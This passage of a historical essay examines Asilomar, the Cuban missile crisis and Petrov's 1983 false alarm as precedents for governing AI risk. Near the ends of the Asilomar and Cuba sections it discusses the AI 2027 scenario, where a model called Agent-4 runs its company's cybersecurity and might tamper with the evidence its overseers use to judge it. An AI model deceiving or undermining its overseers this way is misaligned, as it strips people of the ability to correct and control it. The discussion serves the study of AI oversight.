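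The working group on animal viruses was more relaxed. Most of its members thought that existing guidelines for cancer viruses were enough for most experiments. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, alone wrote a minority report saying that the work should wait for safer carriers of the DNA. A day later the group unanimously endorsed both secure laboratories and safer organisms.

By then Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, had persuaded many people that safer organisms were possible. Before that, they had mostly discussed physical containment, or keeping microbes inside the laboratory. Brenner wanted biologists to disable the microbes as well, so that any that escaped would die. This added a second barrier that did not depend on everyone in the laboratory being careful. If one organism in a thousand escaped and one escapee in a million survived, only one organism in a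 billion would escape and survive. Some participants stayed up that night designing a safer phage, a virus that infects bacteria and can carry DNA into them.

The lawyers spoke on Wednesday evening. Alexander Capron told the scientists that government would insist on a say in their work. Roger Dworkin explained how courts might hold them liable if someone got hurt, and mentioned that the secretary of labor might get final authority over their rules. Berg recalled that some of the scientists "blanched". People who had wanted to carry on now accepted that they had to recommend something. Fredrickson thinks the talks also made the scientists determined to unite and show they could finish what they had begun.

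The organisers wrote a provisional statement overnight and did not plan a vote on it, because they expected to lose. On Thursday morning Brenner asked for a show of hands anyway, on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. The participants argued about details until lunch, when Berg asked who supported the whole statement as a provisional one. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. One observer counted "somewhere about four hands" against it, though Fredrickson names five opponents: Cohen, Watson, Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky.

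That count probably exaggerates how far people agreed. Cohen later said participants with contrary views had been afraid to speak, and that "a steam roller had taken over". The organisers also edited the statement after the vote, and some participants disliked the result. Still, the vote on Brenner's sentence suggests most people wanted to resume the work with safeguards. Participants disagreed mainly about which safeguards to use.

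In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) matched each experiment to one of four levels of containment according to its estimated risk.

| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that biologists can assess and expect to be slight, such as joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
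| Low | New combinations unlikely to make an organism more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that sprays droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of a harmful organism, as with DNA from animal viruses or mammals | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria and carriers |
| High | A possible severe threat to health or the environment | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

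The scientists at Asilomar still deferred experiments involving DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, or cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products. But many of the Type 2 experiments from the 1974 letter could now go ahead at the moderate level with disabled bacteria.

Berg and colleagues admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They had no equivalent of the safety factor in LA-602 and could not say how likely any of the feared accidents was. But their scheme only required biologists to agree roughly which experiments were riskier than others, start with strict precautions, and relax or tighten them as they learned more.

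### The NIH guidelines and the insulin gene

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met immediately after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules. The committee's own first draft that summer drew many critical letters, mostly from people who thought it was too lax. In December the members went through three competing versions line by line, and the NIH published the final guidelines in 1976. The earlier pause had been voluntary, but scientists with NIH grants now had to follow the guidelines or risk losing their funding.

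In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH director had not yet certified. Cloning the gene was a step towards making insulin in bacteria, and a group at Harvard was working on the same problem. William Rutter, the head of Ullrich's laboratory, discussed it with the NIH's deputy director and told Ullrich to destroy the bacteria, which he did in March. After the NIH certified another plasmid in April, Ullrich used it to repeat the work. UCSF announced the success at a press conference in May without mentioning the earlier clone.

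Other NIH officials learned of the violation only when a reporter from *Science* called them. That October, the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field were asking how the Californians had finished so quickly. At a Senate hearing, Adlai Stevenson asked why UCSF's own safety committee had not heard of the violation for months.

Nobody was harmed, and the group lost some time by destroying the clone. But the case is evidence against the idea that scientists can reliably police themselves. The rules were now formal and carried a penalty, and a leading laboratory still broke them while competing for a result much more tempting than most of the work the moratorium had paused. The people who knew about the violation kept it from the public for months.

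By this time new evidence was making the rules look too strict. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts concluded that there was no serious danger of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* turning into an epidemic germ. The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and has changed them nearly thirty times in all. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* describes the Asilomar protocols as still in force in the United States. The framework is still in force, but it now places few limits on ordinary experiments, some of which are simple enough for high schools.

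### Weapons, ethics and the public

At the opening session Baltimore told participants they would not discuss weapons or the genetic engineering of people. Critics have complained about this ever since. Berg replies that such uses were far off, and that the meeting had to deal with experiments people were about to do. He may be right about human genetics, but his reply is weaker for weapons, because one of the meeting's own working groups thought the danger serious enough to recommend banning military uses by treaty. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that participants should have been thinking about deliberate misuse. The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 put biological weapons on the agenda, along with AI.

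Berg and Baltimore both think the participants could agree only because they stuck to scientific questions. Berg doubts that a similar meeting could settle disputes about embryonic stem cells, where people disagree about values. So Asilomar is a poor model for any decision that depends mainly on how much risk other people should bear.

The public had no vote on that at Asilomar. Science for the People, an activist group that included several molecular biologists, sent an open letter asking participants to continue the moratorium until the public could take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Berg points out that journalists made up more than 10 per cent of those present and were free to criticise everything afterwards. That made the meeting far more open than Los Alamos, but the reporters had to stay silent until it ended, so they could not bring in other people's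 views in time to affect its decisions. Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relations between science and democracy, argue that by treating the matter as one of laboratory safety, the scientists also decided which questions the public could ask.

Outsiders did get involved later. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for a time and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. Members of Congress proposed national laws but were too divided to pass one, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

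Many of the scientists had hoped for that result. "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation," Maxine Singer wrote in 1976, because she thought a law would be too inflexible. She had a point, since the NIH could relax its rules far more easily than Congress could have amended a law. Grace cites the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who suspects that the organisers declined to publish one working group's dissent at length because signs of disagreement might have encouraged others to take control. Safeguards adopted to avoid regulation can still be worthwhile, but Asilomar is a less clear example of self-restraint because the scientists acted partly in the expectation that others would restrain them if they didn't.

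### A danger that proved small

Berg now accepts that the people who saw no danger in 1975 were right. Biologists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and he knows of no documented harm to public health. Watson and others could say that the delay achieved nothing. Fredrickson answers that a fair judge must ignore everything learned afterwards, including the enormous benefits and the fact that no disasters occurred. Given what biologists knew in 1974, a short pause was a precaution with little downside.

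But a defender of Asilomar has to apply the same rule to its successes. The absence of disasters does not show that the safeguards worked, because there was little for them to prevent. The disabled bacteria turned out to be hardier than biologists had believed. Grace imagines a case in which dangerous organisms escaped about once a month and the precautions halved the chance of an outbreak. This would be a real improvement if the germ caused stomach aches, but if it could destroy civilisation, the precautions would delay the disaster by about a month.

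Grace also doubts that the participants would have stopped most of the research if it had looked much more dangerous. They did defer a few experiments indefinitely. But many had careers at stake, and some believed on principle that nobody should restrict science.

### Grace's lessons for AI

Grace wanted to know whether people preparing for the risks of AI were attempting something that never works. She found that the biologists had faced several of the same difficulties. The risk was fairly new and hard to reason about, most of the precautions were useful only if the risk was real, and the biologists could not safely learn from their worst mistakes. They still persuaded a profession to act on a danger that nobody had observed. When MIRI released the study, it noted that nobody had independently checked these conclusions.

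She also found two large differences. Leading biologists organised the response themselves, but in 2015 leading AI researchers seldom did so. The biologists were also worried about experiments that were ready to begin, while the AI risks she had in mind were at least fifteen years away. The second difference does not apply to cases like the vote on Agent-4, a model already in use.

That makes the timing more like Asilomar's but removes much of what made the pause easy. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suggested that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach now because competition and commercial pressure are greater. The biologists stopped for a few months alongside their rivals, in a field that depended largely on one funder, whereas OpenBrain would have to stop alone, with DeepCent two months behind and no meeting planned at which both could agree to resume.

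## The Cuban missile crisis and the view that a small group can reason its way out

In October 1962, Kennedy debated his response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba privately with his own advisers. He could not bring most of the people who had to agree into one hall, as Berg later did at Asilomar, because the other side was the Soviet Union, which for six days did not know he had found its missiles.

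People who credit this group with the result have a good case. Six days of secret argument moved Kennedy and most of his advisers from an air strike to a blockade, and six days after that he had a settlement. If he had been forced to act on the first afternoon, he would probably have attacked an island where Soviet troops already had nuclear warheads. Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection *Ask the Experts* that the American success was "about buying time". The psychologist Irving Janis, who popularized the term "groupthink" for agreement that crowds out criticism, judged that ExComm had avoided it.

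### 16 October: leaning towards a strike

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy heard about them on the morning of the 16th. He secretly recorded many of the meetings that followed, so historians can trace much of the argument line by line. The Kennedy Library's transcript of the first session, *Off-the-Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962), includes a warning to check all quotations against the tape, because some words and speakers are uncertain.

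In the Kennedy Library transcript, Secretary of State Dean Rusk began by saying that Kennedy could either order a sudden air strike or build up pressure in a way that gave Khrushchev a chance to back down. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara said that any strike had to come before the missiles were operational, because nobody could promise to destroy them all before the Soviets fired one. He said it also had to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear stores. He expected at least hundreds of Cuban casualties, and more likely two or three thousand. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to attack without warning. He mentioned a blockade only as a follow-up, to keep the Soviets from replacing what the bombs had destroyed.

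By the end of this meeting, which lasted just over an hour, Kennedy had nearly decided to strike the missiles. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, meaning that strike. He left open only whether to bomb more widely and whether to invade. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had to ask whether he had definitely decided against diplomacy.

The strike looked worse by the evening session, recorded in the Kennedy Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba*. The Chiefs now wanted 700 to 1,000 sorties (flights by single aircraft) a day for five days. Taylor reported that they would rather take no military action than strike the missiles alone, because Cuban aircraft would survive to hit back. Kennedy still preferred the narrow strike, since a bigger attack was more likely to start a bigger war. McNamara complained that nobody had thought through the consequences of any of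 these plans, and said he did not know "what kind of a world we live in after we've struck Cuba".

The advisers questioned the evidence too. Bundy asked how the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could tell what kind of missiles these were, because it would be catastrophic to act on a bad guess. McNamara said he had spent part of the day trying to prove that they were not medium-range missiles, and had failed. This is the sort of checking that ExComm's admirers have in mind.

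As the meeting broke up, McNamara set out a third course. The United States would watch Cuba constantly, search ships for offensive weapons, and threaten the Soviet Union with a full nuclear strike at any sign that the missiles were about to be fired. He conceded that this didn't sound very acceptable, but told his colleagues, "wait until you work on the others".

ExComm spent much less time on whether to act at all. The Chiefs thought the missiles substantially changed the military balance, but McNamara thought they did not change it at all, and called the matter "a domestic, political problem". Kennedy had said publicly in September that he would not tolerate offensive weapons in Cuba. He remarked that he should have said "we don't care", but that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025) quotes a later exchange in which Kennedy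 and his brother Robert, the attorney general, agreed that the president would have faced impeachment if he had done nothing. So the earlier threat and the coming election had already limited how ExComm could respond.

### From air strike to blockade

Kennedy was away for most of 17 October, and his advisers met at the State Department without him. The tape of the 16th suggests he stayed away more to keep the crisis secret than to let subordinates speak freely, although admirers of ExComm often give the second reason. He had a trip to Connecticut on his schedule, and Bundy wanted fewer conspicuous meetings at the White House. Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, note that he kept to his announced engagements between the first day's two sessions. His absence may have helped discussion anyway, since people who had just heard the president favour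 a strike could argue against one without contradicting him to his face.

The advisers also wrote rival plans. On the 16th McNamara had asked the State and Defense departments to put the alternatives and their likely consequences on paper that night, and to include both views wherever they disagreed. The State Department's *October 1962*, a list of documents from the crisis, includes a 14-page paper on possible courses of action, a ten-page plan for a "Limited one-time Strike" on the missile sites, and a paper headed "Option II—Blockade".

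Outside advice had less effect. Kennedy shared the secret with two experts on the Soviet Union, Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, and the CIA's director consulted former President Eisenhower. On 18 October Bohlen wrote to Kennedy, advising him to try private diplomacy first because other measures would still be available if it failed. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, finds it hard to explain why Kennedy and his advisers dismissed this idea so easily.

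They had a chance to try it the same day, when the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House. In *Cable from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko on 18 October 1962 meeting*, Gromyko (1962) told Moscow that Kennedy had complained about how Soviet supplies to Cuba were affecting the American public and Congress. Kennedy did not say that he knew about the missiles.

His reason on the 16th had been that a warning would give away the surprise and let the Soviets get their missiles ready. That is a good reason for silence before an air strike but a weaker one before a blockade, which Kennedy had to announce to the world. Defenders of the decision can reply that private talks would have let Khrushchev stall while his troops finished the sites, but the blockade did not stop that work either. Bohlen probably had the stronger argument, and ExComm never considered it properly.

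ExComm did much better at finding the faults in the air strike. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023), a survey of six decades of research, lists the main objections, which were that a strike would miss some missiles, kill many Russians and leave no room for diplomacy. As a last check, on 21 October Kennedy spoke to General Walter Sweeney, the head of Tactical Air Command, who told him that even a large attack would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the missiles. The Soviets had sent 36 medium-range missiles with one-megaton warheads, so at that rate two to four would have survived. On 22 October Kennedy announced the blockade on television, calling it a quarantine because a blockade would legally have required a declaration of war.

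Historians disagree about who changed the group's mind. Glaeser credits a minority around Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, who wanted to give Khrushchev time to think. Bernstein describes a growing majority for the blockade, with the Joint Chiefs and a few others against it. Morgan, relying partly on the sociologist David Gibson, says that the group followed Kennedy's lead. Gibson studied how ExComm's members talked to one another and concluded that they adjusted their arguments to the president's leanings.

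Gibson's other finding reflects less well on the group. Nobody in ExComm could show that a blockade alone would make Khrushchev remove his missiles, and the members reached agreement partly by ceasing to discuss what they would do if it failed. They might then have to bomb missiles that were ready to fire, which McNamara had called unacceptable on the first day. Still, the blockade had one large advantage whether or not it worked, because Kennedy could order a strike later but could not undo one.

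### 27 October and the Jupiter trade

In a long message on the evening of Friday 26 October, Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second message, in which he also demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiters, 15 nuclear missiles stationed in Turkey.

Kennedy had been vague about the Jupiters at the start. On the 16th he said the Soviet move was as if the United States had begun to put medium-range missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddam dangerous". Someone, probably Bundy, answered, "Well, we did, Mr. President." By the 27th Kennedy understood their value in a trade. They were obsolete, and removing them would let Khrushchev present a retreat as a success. Kennedy also thought he could hardly explain an invasion to the world after refusing an offer to trade the missiles.

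Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to answer the first message and ignore the second. They feared that if the United States gave up an ally's missiles under threat, the other NATO members would stop trusting its promises. But Kennedy kept returning to the trade. Michael Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls that afternoon's meeting "a case study of government by exhaustion", in which tired people stumbled towards a compromise.

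News about two U-2s interrupted them. One, collecting air samples near the North Pole, had strayed over the Soviet Far East. A Soviet battery had shot down the other over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy had earlier approved a plan to answer such an attack by striking the battery responsible, and his military advisers now urged him to carry it out. He decided not to, because a strike would kill Soviet soldiers while Khrushchev was offering a deal. This may have been the most important of the times Kennedy slowed the pace of the crisis.

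The formal reply to Khrushchev offered only a promise not to invade. Kennedy closed the meeting at 7:45 p.m. and asked his brother and a few others to stay. He told them that he would also promise to remove the Jupiters, and he swore them to secrecy. Robert Kennedy then took the offer to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and asked for an answer within a day. The bargain had these terms:

- The Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles from Cuba.
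- The United States would promise publicly not to invade.
- The United States would remove the Jupiters from Turkey within four to five months.
- Both governments would keep the promise about the Jupiters secret.

Khrushchev accepted on Sunday 28 October. Glaeser says a handful of American advisers knew of the full bargain, while Bernstein says about half of the top advisers did. Vice President Lyndon Johnson did not know of it.

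The full ExComm did not make the most important American concession, and most of its members had argued against it. Their arguments may still have shaped it, since they worried mainly about how a missile trade would look to allies, and a secret promise dealt with that worry. But this is a smaller achievement than the usual story credits them with. It also depended on a president who was ready to go further than they were. Dobbs found that Kennedy was preparing the way for a public trade in case he needed one.

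### What ExComm did not know

The group got many facts wrong. Most of the examples below come from Dobbs, who compared the White House tapes with Soviet testimony and other American records.

| Subject | What ExComm believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet personnel in Cuba | 6,000 to 8,000 technicians, as McNamara said on 20 October | About 43,000, including heavily armed combat troops |
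| Tactical nuclear warheads, for use on a battlefield | It made no allowance for any | 98 by Dobbs' count, 104 by Morgan's |
| Warheads for the medium-range missiles | Probably in Cuba, place unknown | Mostly in bunkers near Bejucal and Managua, two Cuban towns |
| Reach of those missiles | Washington | New York as well |
| Ships on 24 October | The navy was about to intercept Soviet missile ships | The ships were over 500 miles away, and Khrushchev had turned them back more than a day earlier |
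| Cargo of the freighter *Grozny* | Probably missile fuel | Ammonia for a nickel plant |
| The U-2 shot down over Cuba | An attack that Moscow had ordered | Officers in Cuba acted against Khrushchev's orders |

Morgan's and Dobbs' counts of tactical warheads differ by only six. Morgan lists 104, with 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets, 6 for shore-defence missiles and 6 bombs for aircraft, so the difference is the size of either of the last two items. His total of 164 for the island also includes 60 warheads for longer-range missiles. McNamara and other American veterans of the crisis learned about the tactical warheads only in 1992, when a Soviet general mentioned them at a conference in Havana.

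Discussion in the Cabinet Room could not have revealed an order that Khrushchev had given to his own troops, but some of the other facts were available elsewhere in the government. CIA officials had already worked out what the *Grozny* was carrying. On 16 October the agency's deputy director had described one guarded site, which Dobbs identifies as the Bejucal bunker, as the best candidate for a warhead store. Analysts later dismissed it because it had a single fence, whereas similar sites in the Soviet Union had several. On 26 October the CIA's director showed Kennedy a photograph of a Luna and pointed out that it could carry a nuclear warhead, but nobody followed this up.

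Secrecy gave ExComm several days to argue before the public and Congress could press for action, but it probably also made such mistakes harder to catch, because it kept the evidence from people who might have noticed them. McNamara said at the first meeting that the Pentagon had stopped sending copies of the U-2 film to the commands that normally studied it.

News from the Atlantic was also slow. Neither McNamara nor his deputy saw the messages between the Pentagon and the ships enforcing the blockade, and even emergency messages took about four hours to get through. An intelligence note of 25 October in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath* reported that Soviet ships were still turning away from their course for Cuba, as they had the day before. Khrushchev had begun recalling the missile ships two days before the note.

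A smaller group had already reduced the time ExComm had to work with. On 10 September, Bundy and a few other senior officials decided that U-2 flights over the middle of Cuba were too risky, after China had shot down a U-2 and another had strayed over Soviet territory. The first medium-range missiles had reached Cuba the day before. The decision led to a five-week gap in direct flights, and Morgan thinks a flight as early as 15 September might have found the missiles. Kennedy would then have had more time for diplomacy. Bundy's group had also deliberated, but in reducing the risk of losing a U-2, it unknowingly raised the risk of finding the missiles late.

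### What an invasion would have met

The blockade postponed the use of force but did not rule it out. If Khrushchev refused to settle, the plan was to bomb Cuba for several days and then land more than 90,000 troops. According to Morgan, Kennedy told the military to be ready to begin on 29 or 30 October. Glaeser thinks Kennedy would more likely than not have gone ahead, though his preparations for a public trade suggest that he would have tried that first.

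The bombing would almost certainly have missed many of the tactical warheads, because the Americans did not know where the warheads were. The invaders would then have met a Soviet force armed with nuclear weapons and more than five times as large as McNamara had estimated. The Soviets had placed three cruise missiles near the American naval base at Guantánamo, which had a garrison of 5,000 Marines. Each missile had a 14-kiloton warhead, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

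Khrushchev might not have permitted the use of these weapons. The Soviet commander in Cuba at first had authority to use them against a landing, but Moscow later kept that decision for itself. However, the officers who shot down Anderson's U-2 had disobeyed an order from Moscow even though they were not yet fighting an invasion. The cruise missile warheads had no locks, so a lieutenant and a couple of technicians could have launched a missile.

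Morgan thinks nuclear weapons would probably have been used if the Americans had invaded, and calls it a "cop-out" to reply that nobody knows what would have happened. Dobbs is more cautious, and thinks Khrushchev might conceivably have accepted the humiliation or struck back in Berlin instead. Morgan's case is stronger for a single use by local troops than for a general war, because Khrushchev knew how far behind he was. Bernstein estimates that in a first exchange the United States could have launched about 3,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 250. But nobody in ExComm could have weighed any of this before deciding whether to invade, because they didn't know the tactical warheads were there.

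### The decisions in Moscow

Khrushchev also decided with a small group. By his own account, he was visiting Bulgaria in May 1962 when he thought of sending the missiles. He wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to make up for the Soviet Union's shortage of long-range missiles, and he resented the Jupiters in Turkey. He did not ask his intelligence analysts how the Americans would react. Gromyko warned him that the missiles would cause a political explosion in the United States, but he went ahead. In the Presidium, the party's ruling council, only his deputy Anastas Mikoyan openly objected. Aides and Cuban officials suggested sending conventional forces and announcing a defence treaty, which might have deterred an invasion without provoking a crisis, but Khrushchev refused. In September, when Kennedy publicly warned him against putting offensive weapons in Cuba, he responded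 by sending more tactical nuclear warheads.

ExComm understood little of this. Bernstein says that no member suggested Khrushchev might be trying to defend Cuba, and that hardly anyone considered the missile shortage. He somewhat understates how much they said about the shortage, since Taylor, Rusk, Bundy and two State Department officials all raised it in some form on the first day. But the discussion kept returning to Berlin, and nobody used the shortage to work out what Khrushchev might accept.

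Khrushchev changed his mind more than once in the last days. After sending his first offer, he read a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann that proposed trading the Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba, and he added the removal of the Jupiters to his demands. Then his troops shot down Anderson's plane without permission, and Fidel Castro urged him to launch a full nuclear strike if the Americans invaded, after which he decided to settle quickly.

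Soviet leaders therefore deserve part of the credit that people give to ExComm. The Friday offer had not mentioned Turkey, so Khrushchev might even have settled without the removal of the Jupiters, although Kennedy had no safe way to find out. The Soviet record is also evidence against trusting small groups in general. Khrushchev and the Presidium made a reckless decision in May and a prudent one in October, after Khrushchev had seen how quickly events were slipping out of his control.

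### An AI crisis committee

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* would have days or weeks to decide, roughly as ExComm did, rather than minutes. It would not have ExComm's secrecy, because the leak about Agent-4 comes before the committee exists. This might not be a disadvantage, since public pressure in the story pushes the committee towards slowing down, whereas officials in 1962 feared that publicity would force Kennedy to attack at once.

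The committee also has nobody who can go against the majority, as Kennedy did on 27 October when he offered to remove the Jupiter missiles despite opposition from most of ExComm. But on 16 October Kennedy was close to ordering a strike, and his authority would have made that mistake easier. It would be safer to give the person in charge the power to delay a dangerous step than the power to order one alone.

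Wrong information is the hardest problem. The Soviets could hide warheads from American cameras, but they couldn't alter the film. Agent-4 runs its company's cybersecurity, so it might be able to tamper with the evidence that the committee uses to judge it. More debate would not help if all the members were relying on the same false report. They would need some evidence from people and machines that Agent-4 could not reach.

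The committee could also prefer steps that would be tolerable even if it had the facts wrong. The blockade was dangerous, and during it the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 came close to using a nuclear torpedo. But unlike an invasion, it did not require Kennedy to know how many warheads were in Cuba. Isolating Agent-4 while outsiders examined it would have the same advantage, although the committee would have to accept that DeepCent might catch up in the meantime.

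## Petrov, Arkhipov and the view that one person can stop it

At the time, nobody in Washington or Moscow knew how close B-59 may have come to firing its torpedo. Some people conclude from cases like this that avoiding a catastrophe can depend on one person far from any committee. Their favourite example is Stanislav Petrov, who had minutes to decide and nobody to consult.

Their case appears strong. In September 1983 the Soviet leadership seriously feared a surprise attack. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and NATO was preparing an exercise that would simulate the use of nuclear weapons. Then a new satellite system reported five American missiles. Petrov's instructions were to confirm the attack. He was only half sure that the alarm was false, but he reported it as false, and he was right. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he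 says that nobody would have questioned a report of an attack.

### The night of 26 September 1983

Petrov was mainly an engineer. He helped run the department that wrote the warning system's algorithms, and took regular 12-hour shifts as duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for its satellites south of Moscow. In a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, he said he had written the emergency protocol himself. That night he supervised about 120 technicians and officers.

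Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red panel lit up with the word "launch". The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that he and his staff were in shock for 15 seconds (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*). About a minute after the first alarm the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to a warning of a missile attack. Hoffman later wrote the fullest account of the night in his book *The Dead Hand*.

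No rule set how long Petrov could think. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which relies mainly on Hoffman's book, reports that he had ten minutes to decide, but he took less than five. Soviet leaders would then have had about 12 minutes to wake up, take in his report and choose a response. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Other specialists watching the satellite's pictures could not see a launch.

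Petrov called his superiors and told them that the system had malfunctioned. He then waited 15 minutes, according to the Sun Journal, or 23, according to the BBC, to find out whether he was right.

The alert had already gone up the chain of command automatically when Petrov telephoned headquarters. He could not hold it back, and he used the call to tell the people who had it that he thought it was wrong. Some retellings simplify the story by leaving out the call. The BBC's article first says that Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors, then describes him calling headquarters. History News Network's *The Slaughter Bench of History* says the warning was stopped before it went up the chain.

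### Why he doubted the alarm

His main reason was that there were too few missiles. He had been trained to expect hundreds in an American first strike, because a handful would leave the Soviet Union able to destroy the United States in return. He also knew the satellite system had flaws. The military had formally accepted it only the previous December, and Russia Matters reports that it was not fully ready even then. The strength of the alert also made him suspicious. A signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer would treat it as a missile, and he was not sure a real missile's signal could have passed them all in those conditions.

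Petrov also gave the reason that ground radar had not confirmed a launch, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that the radars could give at most 15 minutes' warning of an attack, while the satellites might give 30. The radars would therefore have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack, and Petrov decided within five. The lack of a radar detection became good evidence only later, when other people could have used it.

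Petrov gave different accounts of his motives. In TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), he says he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. But in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he says he had no time to think about that and was only judging how far to trust the computer. He consistently said he had been unsure, putting the odds at 50–50 in several interviews and telling the Sun Journal that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure.

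Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight, and Forden and colleagues explain how this could have happened. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up and viewed Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana from a very shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. But close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up, and high clouds could then reflect sunlight into the infrared sensors, creating a glare that looked like a missile's exhaust. As sunlight caught one cloud after another, the computer counted more launches.

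Forden and colleagues called this a guess, but other evidence fits it. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle.

If the explanation is right, the five reported launches all had the same cause, so they were not independent evidence of an attack. The computer treated each new flash as making an attack more likely. Its 28 or 29 checks probably had the same weakness, since repeatedly testing a misleading signal would not reveal why it was misleading. Petrov did not know about the sunlight, but he was right to look for evidence that did not come from the satellite.

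### Podvig's objection

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces and a co-author of both articles on the sunlight, doubts that Petrov prevented a war. The popular story assumes that the Soviet Union had a policy of launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that it did not. By his account, an alarm would have had to pass through these stages before anything was launched:

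1. The computer at Serpukhov-15 sends the alarm automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army, and the duty officer adds his own assessment.
2. That command centre, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff each have a chance to assess the alarm.
3. If the General Staff believes it, the duty officer there arranges a conference call, probably between the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone.
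4. If they agree, they issue a "preliminary command". In peacetime the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command makes them able to.
5. The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
6. The leaders may then order a launch, or decide against one if, for example, a single missile looks like an accident.

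On this account, a mistaken report by Petrov could at worst have led to the preliminary command. Podvig thinks even that was unlikely, because Petrov's superiors also knew the system was unreliable and would probably have spotted the error.

Podvig says that the Soviet Union had little choice but to adopt this patient procedure, even though it expected to be attacked, because of its geography. It had no radars close to the United States, so its leaders could not count on having enough time to confirm a warning and act on it before the first warheads landed. In the late 1960s a government commission considered launch on warning and chose instead to build forces that could survive a strike and then retaliate. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s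 the Soviet Union began preparing to fire back while an attack was still going on, but even this plan required some warheads to have exploded first.

Earlier false alarms support Podvig's view. In January 1978, for example, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing his equipment to a visiting party official and ran training data simulating an attack from China through the live computer. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to land, and nobody had started the launch procedure. But relations with the United States were much worse in 1983, and the 1978 alarm showed an attack from China rather than the United States, so the staff might have been slower to dismiss the 1983 alarm.

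### How good the evidence for the procedure is

Podvig concedes that almost no documents exist on Soviet nuclear accidents, and that historians have to rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. One of his main witnesses on the launch procedure is Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the commission overseeing the Soviet arms industry since the 1960s. Podvig's research site, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), published notes that Khromov handwrote in a copy of a book on Russian nuclear forces. Khromov says that Soviet leaders could order retaliation only after the first nuclear explosions on their territory.

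Other experts disagree. Bruce Blair (2014), an American authority on nuclear command, wrote that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes the Soviet command system as built on that principle. In 2000, Podvig himself, with his co-authors, found it unclear who could have authorised a launch in 1983, and called the incident "all but disastrous". Podvig also accepts that the equipment would have allowed a launch before any warhead landed, so restraint depended on the leaders following the procedure.

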